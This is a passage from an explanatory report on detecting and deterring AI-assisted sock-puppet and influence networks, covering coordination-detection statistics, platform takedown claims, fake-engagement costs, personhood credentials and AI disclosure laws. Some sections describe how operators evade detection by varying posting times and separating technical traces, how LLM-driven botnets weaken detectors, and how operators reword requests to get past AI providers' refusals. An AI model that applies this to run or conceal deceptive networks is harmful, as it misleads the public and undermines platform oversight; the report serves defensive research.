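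Autistic writers may face a smaller disadvantage. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. With posts cut to equal length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The researchers could not confirm who was autistic, and some of the later posts may have been AI-generated.

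A detector can correctly identify text as AI-generated even when a real person runs the account. A dyslexic user who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a post, for example, is still the person described in the profile. The experiment on AI-written messages found that people commonly use AI to write. If a platform treats generated text as proof of a fake account, it will punish more real people as these tools spread, even if its detector never misclassifies text.

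Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their detectors to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. Human review matters most for users whose ordinary writing resembles a model's. Averaging many posts makes a detector more accurate overall, but it doesn't protect these users, because their style raises the score of nearly everything they write.

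## Finding coordination between accounts

Comparing accounts can reveal evidence that a detector misses when it scores them one at a time. A person who reposts 20 articles about a mining dispute may just be interested in the subject. But if 50 seemingly unrelated accounts repost the same 20 articles in the same hour, one operator probably controls them, however convincing each profile looks.

### Why groups give themselves away

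Operators run many accounts so that the accounts can work together, for example to promote a candidate or attack a journalist. The accounts therefore tend to have the same targets, and often share working hours, pictures or computers. Giving each persona a better biography doesn't remove these links.

Shared usernames can be a simple sign of coordination. Anyone on Twitter could change their username, but Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found 23 accounts that took the same one within five days. They suspected that someone was trying to keep using an established persona after complaints to Twitter. Six other accounts passed around seven usernames, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and posed as fundraisers for both sides.

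The researchers also ran a bot detector on the accounts in three of their case studies. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to get high bot scores, but in two of the three cases most of them got scores typical of humans. Comparing accounts can therefore expose a persona run by hand, such as an office worker posing as a retired miner, provided that the same office also runs other personas. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of these methods, points out that two accounts can be linked by what they do even if they never reply to each other.

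### From shared traces to clusters

An investigator guesses what an operation's accounts would have in common, then chooses a trace to compare. A trace is a recorded action or detail that several accounts can share, such as a link, an image, a posting time or the internet address used to log in. Software lists the traces each account left and drops accounts with too few to judge. It then measures how similar each pair of accounts is and connects the pairs that are more alike than chance would explain. Most accounts end up with no connections, and a person examines the clusters that remain.

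Pacheco and colleagues tried this with five traces:

| Shared trace | Setting | What the clusters included |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Twitter accounts that people had submitted to a bot detector | Accounts that took over one another's names |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts, some for the protesters and some against |
| Order of hashtags | 2018 American elections | 1,809 accounts, including gun-control campaigners |
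| Reposts | Syrian civil war | Groups for and against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation |
| Posts in the same half-hours | Cryptocurrency | Accounts that talked up coins, apparently to raise the price |

The method needs no labelled examples of fake accounts, so it can find a campaign that looks nothing like earlier ones. But the investigator needs a good guess about which trace of coordination to look for. An investigator who compares only images will miss a network whose accounts post the same links.

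Using several traces reduces this risk, but merging them into one network can make separate campaigns hard to tell apart. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) cites evidence that keeping a separate layer for each trace uncovers groups that a merged network would miss.

### How much overlap chance explains

Suppose that 10,000 links are in circulation and each account shares 20 of them at random. Take any five of the links that one account shared. The chance that a second account's 20 links include all five is

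(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ÷ (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

There are 15,504 ways to choose five links from 20. Multiplying the probability that two accounts share one particular set of five by that number, with a small correction to exclude pairs that share more than five, gives the probability that they share exactly five: about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly 3 in 10 billion.

If an investigator already suspected those two accounts, their sharing five links would be very strong evidence against them. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 140 pairs would share five links by chance. An investigator who searches a whole platform therefore needs a stricter test. Requiring six shared links would reduce the expected number of pairs that match by chance to about 0.5.

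Real users favor popular links, however, so innocent overlap is far more common than it would be if they chose at random. Suppose that half of each account's links come from the 100 most popular stories and half from the other 9,900. The chance that two independent accounts share at least five links rises to about 1 in 1,300. Among a million accounts, around 375 million pairs would share that many.

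Researchers therefore give rare items more weight. A common formula is

weight = ln(1 + number of accounts ÷ number that used the item).

Among a million accounts, a link gets a weight of 1.1 if half of them shared it and 11.5 if only ten did. Software multiplies each account's use of an item by the item's weight, then compares the resulting lists for two accounts. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

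This still doesn't allow for how active the accounts are, because two very busy accounts will overlap a lot anyway. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compare each pair with a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like if accounts acted independently. In principle, it keeps every account as active and every item as popular as before, but shuffles which accounts used which items. The researchers approximate this with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels, then calculate

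p = (1 + draws at least as similar as the real pair) ÷ (1 + all draws).

A small p-value means that independent accounts would rarely be this similar. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so its overlap was suspicious. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means that nearly all independent pairs with that much activity would be at least as similar.

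The researchers did this separately for reposts, hashtags and links, and got the best average results by multiplying the p-values. A pair with a p-value of 0.05 for each trace would score 0.05³ = 0.000125, making it more suspicious than a pair with 0.01 for one trace and 1 for the other two. The researchers then multiplied together the scores each account had with all its partners. Because the traces and partners aren't independent, the result can rank accounts but isn't the probability that an account is innocent.

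They tested the method on nine operations that a platform had already identified, alongside other accounts that posted about related topics at the same time. The table gives the AUC, on the same scale as for single-account classifiers, and the share of each operation's accounts that were active enough to test:

| Operation | Accounts active enough to test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 82% | 1.00 |
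| Cuba | 85% | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 29% | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 77% | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 82% | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 18% | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 47% | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 71% | 0.34 |

The average AUC was about 0.75. For Iran 6 the method did worse than guessing, since it tended to rank the comparison accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own. Perhaps the comparison users had a strong common interest and the operators did not all push the same material.

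Only about half of all the operations' accounts were active enough to test, so a persona that seldom reposts or shares links may escape this method altogether. Nearly half of the accounts tested were fake. That share is far lower on a real platform, so more of the method's flags would be wrong there.

### Fans, activists and unions

Even a perfect null model can show only that accounts are not acting independently, which is also true of many real people. If a union emails its members a link at noon and asks them to send it to the transport minister, hundreds of accounts will post the same link to the same target within an hour. Fans who organise to make a song trend will look much the same, as will strangers who use a news site's share button, because these buttons often fill in the text of the post.

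The largest cluster in Pacheco and colleagues' hashtag study, with 404 accounts on one day, came from an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf when someone died from gun violence. The users had presumably signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws. Their accounts were automated and coordinated, but that doesn't make them sock puppets.

Political scientists use similar statistics to study legislators. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (2023) describes how they look for pairs who sponsor more of the same bills than chance would predict, and take this as a sign of collaboration. Such a pattern between accounts does not by itself show that the accounts are fake.

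Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model ignores topics and communities, so some of the overlap they find may reflect shared interests. Comparing union members only with other union members would help, but an investigator still needs evidence about who is behind the accounts. Shared interests can't explain why one computer controls 40 accounts presented as strangers in different cities. Real union members have their own phones, homes and employers, and a reporter could meet them.

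### What rewriting hides

Repeated text is the easiest trace of coordination for a language model to remove, and losing it could seriously hurt some investigations. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by their reposts, wording, links, hashtags and images. After filtering, only reposts and wording connected any accounts. In the clusters based on wording, several accounts had copied the same templates. If a model had reworded those posts, reposts might have been the only useful trace left.

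Rewording a post leaves its target and links unchanged. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested that operators who used GPT-2 to paraphrase their posts would probably keep the same hashtags. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write replies to real users. The replies looked natural, but the accounts posed as conservatives and had the same political targets.

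A model may also leave a common structure in all the posts it writes for a network. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, examined accounts whose personas were supposedly from Australia, the United States or the Philippines. They judged it very likely that the network came from China and used a language model, based on its coordinated messages and the structure of its posts.

Rewriting posts doesn't change when they appear either. Meta found that one Russian network prepared Facebook Pages months ahead of the Hungarian election, then renamed them all at the same time just before its campaign began. Another network, which Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used language models to write unique articles for its websites, but some of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession. Software can delay posts, but not for long if the client wants a response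 to today's news.

Shared devices, internet addresses and phone numbers can link accounts that have never posted anything. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to use once they were older. These accounts had hardly any text for a detector to analyze. Operators know that technical links can expose them. The Iranian network that posed as African nurses and activists took steps to reduce technical overlaps between its accounts. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a work report that recommended keeping accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

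Schroeder and colleagues expect that agents could make such precautions easier, for example by varying their posting times. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their simulated botnet, GraphMind, substantially weakened both text-based and graph-based detectors.

Accounts that never boost one another, pick the same target or post at the same time are hard to connect, but they also can't do much to create a false impression of consensus.

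### Meta's claim that detection still works

In August 2026, Meta concluded that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It said that all the networks in its report had used AI, and that it had found them through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. This is good evidence that using AI does not make a network undetectable.

Meta's report is much weaker evidence about what share of networks Meta catches, because it counts only those Meta found. If Meta removed ten networks, there might have been 12 in total or 100, and the report would be the same. The problem would be worse if AI mainly helped careful operators. Meta would still catch careless ones by the usual methods, so detection would appear to work as well as before even as the share of networks caught fell.

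Meta found at least one network, the International Burke Institute's accounts, through information OpenAI shared rather than through its own monitoring. The accounts may have escaped attention because they had few followers.

Tips from outside investigators could help measure how many networks Meta misses. If investigators independently discovered 20 networks and Meta had already found 15 of them, that would suggest Meta catches about 75%, although the estimate would be too high if some networks were easy for everyone to find. Meta could also hire testers to run harmless networks and count how many its staff detected. Meta publishes an estimate of the share of Facebook's daily users that are fake accounts, but its threat report gives no such estimate for coordinated networks.

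Meta's report says that defenders have an advantage but probably won't keep it indefinitely, and that the company had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about the strain that AI data centres put on the electricity grid and household bills, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had not described the operators, their ties to China, how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing. TechRadar also reported that X had suspended the offending accounts, but Axios said it was unclear what action X would take.

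Darren Linvill tried to check X's claim using a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts. He searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. Some of the posts in X's announcement had also appeared in OpenAI's June report on "Data Center Bandwagon", so Linvill concluded that the two cases were clearly connected.

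An outsider could therefore confirm that some of the accounts existed, posted about the same obscure subject in the same month and reached almost nobody. Linvill could not confirm from the search that there were 200,000 accounts or that one operator controlled them. The search covered only posts with that hashtag, so some of the remaining 140 or so data-centre accounts may have had an audience.

The result fits what Linvill had said in June about the search for a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We haven't found much."

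Public posts alone would have been poor evidence of coordination in this case, because many of the accounts linked to genuine local news about electricity prices, as real opponents of data centres do. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. X presumably had technical evidence that distinguished the bot farm from real opponents, but it didn't publish any. Its owner, Elon Musk, also has companies that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen of Chinese propaganda on this subject came from a technology company with a "vested interest".

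### What researchers can see

Platforms used to make such checks easier. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that they often gave outside researchers the posts from networks they had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

On 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought Twitter, the company gave a research consortium data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. It had traced three to China and three to Iran. Researchers at Stanford and the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, found that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes. They could also discuss how well the evidence supported Twitter's view of who was responsible. Linvill had to investigate the 2026 bot farm on X without a dataset like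 this, starting from a hashtag in a screenshot.

DiResta blames the change on political pressure from critics in Congress and elsewhere, who portrayed contact between platforms, researchers and government as censorship. DiResta helped run the work that ended and so is not a neutral source, but information about the bot farm on X is clearly missing.

Platforms have login records and device details, while outside researchers can follow a network from one platform to another. The Stanford team once found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified as part of influence operations, including 81 with links to China. Without platform data, outside researchers rely mainly on public traces such as wording, links and posting times, so a model that rewrites every post hinders them more than it hinders the platforms.

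The shortage of data also affects new detection methods. Silva and colleagues say that platforms' lack of transparency makes it extremely difficult to get data on past and current operations. Their nine test cases use accounts that a platform had already caught, probably before language models were in wide use. A method that identifies Venezuelan operators almost perfectly in that data might do much worse against a network of AI agents. Outside researchers can't find out until a platform releases data from such a network.

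## Making false identities harder to run

Platforms, AI companies and governments can make sock puppets harder to run without first working out which accounts are fake. An operator has to obtain accounts, get them past a platform's checks, present a believable location and history, and write posts. Honest users have to take most of the same steps, so a measure that makes a step harder for operators usually makes it harder for honest users too.

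### What fake accounts and engagement cost

Since 2019, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga have repeatedly bought fake engagement to see how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views.

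The researchers put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. They give the same total for a separate test of advertising, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. But their ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers came to about $230, so the cost was small either way.

| Platform | Price of a fake account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2025 |
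|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | almost 100% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50% of the accounts in 2025, compared with 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Bluesky was new to the experiment, but leaving it out barely changes the average. Sellers also took longer to deliver. They supplied 76.5% of orders within three days, down from about 96% in 2024.

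Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it, so customers who had bought likes on those platforms still had most of them a month later.

Removal does make accounts more expensive for an operator who needs them to last:

cost per surviving account = price ÷ share of accounts that survive.

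By this measure, 1,000 Instagram accounts that lasted five weeks would cost about €10, and 1,000 VKontakte accounts would cost about €18,000. The comparison is rough because the accounts that delivered the engagement may differ from those on sale. The purchase price matters less for an elaborate persona than for an amplifier account. A persona with six months of conversations and some real followers takes six months to replace, however quickly a model can write. The experiment tested amplifiers on non-political posts and didn't measure how long a careful persona would survive. Removing accounts faster also means removing more real people's accounts by mistake, unless detection improves too.

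Operators who can't attract followers can buy an audience. For the advertising test, the researchers easily bought accounts that were ready to advertise on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They ran advertisements from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views for €130, but only 200 likes, about one for every thousand views. They left VKontakte out of this test because it required complex identity checks under government control.

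### Checks at sign-up

Sign-up checks are meant to make opening accounts in bulk harder. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote software that could register accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram. X and Instagram usually required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software, but an outside service could solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. Facebook also blocked accounts that the researchers opened by hand. Bluesky allowed those accounts, which suggests that its checks had stopped the automation but not the false identities.

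Many platforms ask for a phone number, but sellers rent out numbers that can receive a verification code. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that one person can obtain many phone numbers and email addresses, so two accounts with different contact details may still belong to the same person. Virtual cards weaken credit card checks in the same way.

A fee is harder to avoid. Charging one euro per account would add €1,000 to the cost of a thousand accounts, which might be too much for a spammer but would matter little to a government. The fee would also keep out some people who can't afford it or can't pay online.

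Checking identity documents is stricter, but Adler and colleagues note that AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people with their passports. Honest users also have to give a platform far more information than it needs, and a data breach could expose all of it. About 850 million people have no official identity document.

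### Showing where an account is based

In November 2025, X began to show the country or region where an account appears to be based, which makes it harder for someone abroad to pose as a local. A similar label on Facebook could have exposed the Iranian operators who posed as African nurses. But it would probably have made the Pakistani military's invented Balochi activists more convincing, because their operators presumably worked in the country where the activists claimed to live.

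Operators can get around a location label by using a VPN or hiring someone in the right country. The label can also cast suspicion on real people. An exile who writes about politics in their home country will look like a foreign impostor, and a dissident who uses a VPN for safety may appear to have something to hide. The label is a useful clue for readers who already know that people move, travel and use VPNs to protect themselves.

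### Proving personhood without giving a name

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues propose that each issuer give a person no more than one. The system would work like this:

1. A person shows an issuer, such as a tax office, that they are real and don't already have its credential. This relies on something that happened offline, such as a visit to an office or the checks behind a passport.
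2. The issuer creates a digitally signed credential, which the person keeps on their phone.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself.
4. The phone also gives the forum a pseudonym, which it could calculate from a secret in the credential and the forum's name. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. It produces a different one on every other site, so sites can't use the pseudonyms to match their users.

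The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true but tells them nothing else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. Ben shows her one ball, hides both behind his back, then shows her either the same ball or the other one and asks whether he switched them. If the balls were identical, Ana could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). If she gets all 20 right, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red. Similarly, a forum can become confident that a phone holds a valid credential without learning whose it is. Even if the issuer and the forum pooled their records, they should not be able to connect the account to a name.

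Credentials would make it harder to run many accounts. If a forum accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, a person with one credential from each issuer could open at most 15 accounts. An operator who wanted 1,000 would need the credentials of 67 people. The limit would apply whether a model or a person wrote the posts. It would also stop banned users from repeatedly returning with new accounts.

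But a credential doesn't show that a profile is true. Someone could use their own credential to pose as a nurse in Lagos, or to open an account and then let a model run it. Adler and colleagues argue that such deception would do less damage without hundreds of other accounts to support it. That is plausible, but their paper is a proposal and doesn't test the effect on sock puppets. Its many authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and digital identity companies, which may benefit if the idea is adopted.

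### Renting, exclusion and the issuer's power

The simplest way around the limit is to pay people for the use of their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites don't restrict how often someone can use a credential. They compare these farms to existing services in which people solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each.

An operator who rented credentials from 1,000 people at a hypothetical €20 each would pay €20,000. That is about 2,500 times the price of 1,000 Instagram accounts in the NATO centre's experiment, but a state could easily afford it. Requiring holders to renew their credentials regularly would make long rentals harder. If a forum strictly limited accounts, people who rented out their credentials would also give up their own place on it, but this would not deter those who never planned to use it.

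Requiring credentials could also shut out people who can't get them, such as refugees without papers. Adler and colleagues suggest allowing several kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. Both measures weaken the defence somewhat, because more issuers would let each person hold more accounts, and sock puppet operators could also use the services left open.

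The issuer's power may be the hardest problem. A government could deny credentials to its critics, and any issuer could secretly create extra ones for its own use. This matters especially for sock puppets because governments and armed forces run some of the largest networks. If platforms accepted credentials from every state, a state could give its own operators as many as they needed, but rejecting distrusted states would exclude their citizens, including dissidents. Outside audits and non-government issuers might help, but someone would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

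### The case for anonymous speech

People have good reasons to hide their names, such as when employees report wrongdoing or when people in authoritarian countries can go to prison for a post. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Real-name rules would make such speech dangerous, and operators with stolen identity documents could still get around the rules.

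Personhood credentials are a better compromise in principle, because they limit the number of accounts without revealing names. If a forum allowed one account per person, a civil servant who posts as "Nightjar" could keep the pseudonym but couldn't open a second account to agree with the first.

Speakers also need to believe that the system protects them. Someone who doesn't understand zero-knowledge proofs, or doesn't trust the government that issued the credential, may decide not to post. Readers may dismiss those who stay unverified as bots. A credential also doesn't stop websites from tracking people through their browsers, or an AI agent from identifying them from what they write. These are strong reasons to keep credentials optional, at least for ordinary discussion.

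### Refusals and bans by AI companies

AI companies can make writing and planning harder for operators by refusing requests and banning users. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both, but operators often reworded their requests or did part of the work elsewhere. In the NATO centre's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts for a system that published them on all seven platforms and needed no human help after set-up. Providers have little reason to refuse a request for a single harmless post.

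Stricter refusals would inconvenience honest users with similar requests, such as a novelist writing an internet troll's dialogue or a teacher preparing examples of propaganda. To find operators whose requests look harmless individually, a provider also has to examine users' activity more broadly, which gives those users less privacy.

None of this stops an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, so bans mainly affect people who want the convenience or quality of a commercial service. The most lasting benefit of bans may be the information that providers gather before banning someone. Information from OpenAI helped Meta find the International Burke Institute's accounts, which simply refusing requests would not have done.

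### Laws that require disclosure

Disclosure laws require people or companies to reveal that AI is involved. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Its several duties fall on different people.

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* limits this duty to systems that communicate directly with people in a genuine two-way exchange. An agent that argues with strangers on Facebook would seem to qualify, but a chatbot whose replies an employee pastes in by hand would not, because it doesn't communicate directly with readers.

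The Commission's guidelines go further for agents, which must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The second requirement is more relevant to sock puppets, because a persona can disclose that it is AI without disclosing its sponsor.

Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text. Such marks can help investigators, but operators may be able to remove them by altering the text, or avoid them by using an open-weight model without the marking code. Accounts that only repost human writing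 contain nothing to mark. Posts that honest people polish with AI will carry the same marks as posts from an operator's personas.

A separate duty to disclose covers people and organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency* notes an exception for text that a human has reviewed, if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The exception makes sense for newspapers, but a front organisation could also claim it by inventing an editor. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the Act's term for users of AI systems, "deployers", excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. Someone who runs a few sock puppets to win an argument may therefore have no duty to disclose.

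California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, if the operator also means to deceive the person about the content of the message. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. As passed, the law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. An operator who approves each post, or who only wants to inflame an argument between elections, could argue that the law doesn't apply.

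These laws mostly bind honest operators, such as a shop that runs a chatbot, because they require operators to label their own accounts, and a labelled sock puppet is useless. Enforcement also requires an operator that regulators can find and punish. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Such fines are a serious threat to a company with a European office and a reputation to protect, but they matter little to a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous freelancer. Labels could also help these operators if readers come to assume that every unlabelled account belongs to a person.

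The laws may still affect intermediary companies. LKM, the French agency that Anthropic linked to about 70 fake news sites, has an address and presumably assets in the EU. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" (European Commission, *AI Act*). That ban might cover some of the worst campaigns, though a regulator would still have to show who ran them.

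### Removing the profit and sharing evidence

Schroeder and colleagues want to make manipulation less profitable. They suggest that platforms pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Platforms have a financial reason to resist, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores, but they warn that governments could use such powers against platforms they dislike.

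These measures would hurt operators who make money from traffic, but not a government that runs personas at a loss. Platforms would also still have to identify fake engagement before they could discount it. If they punished accounts for receiving fake engagement, honest creators could suffer, because a rival could cheaply make a genuine account look fraudulent. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 could buy 156,000 fake views on X. Discounting the views without penalising the creator would reduce this risk.

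Schroeder and colleagues also want to disrupt the businesses that sell manipulation. Payment records offer one way to find them, but Latvia's financial intelligence unit could reliably trace only four of the NATO centre's ten payments. Many of the others went through services that pool customers' money. One cryptocurrency address that apparently belonged to a seller based in Russia had received about $265,000 in 26 months. Sanctions could make it harder for such a seller to cash out, though sellers can easily create new addresses.

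Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies, to address the shortage of shared evidence. It would set common standards for evidence, give approved researchers secure access to data and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could then act on these reports instead of relying on what a platform says about itself. The observatory would make operations riskier to run because investigators could compare an operator's activity across several platforms.

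The NATO centre's dealings with TikTok show the value and limits of outside reports. After the researchers shared a sample of manipulated posts, the fake activity on those posts disappeared, but similar activity on posts they had not shared stayed online. An observatory would need strict privacy rules and a way to correct mistakes, since a verified report that wrongly named a real activist could do more harm than one platform's error. It would still depend on platforms to share their login and device records.
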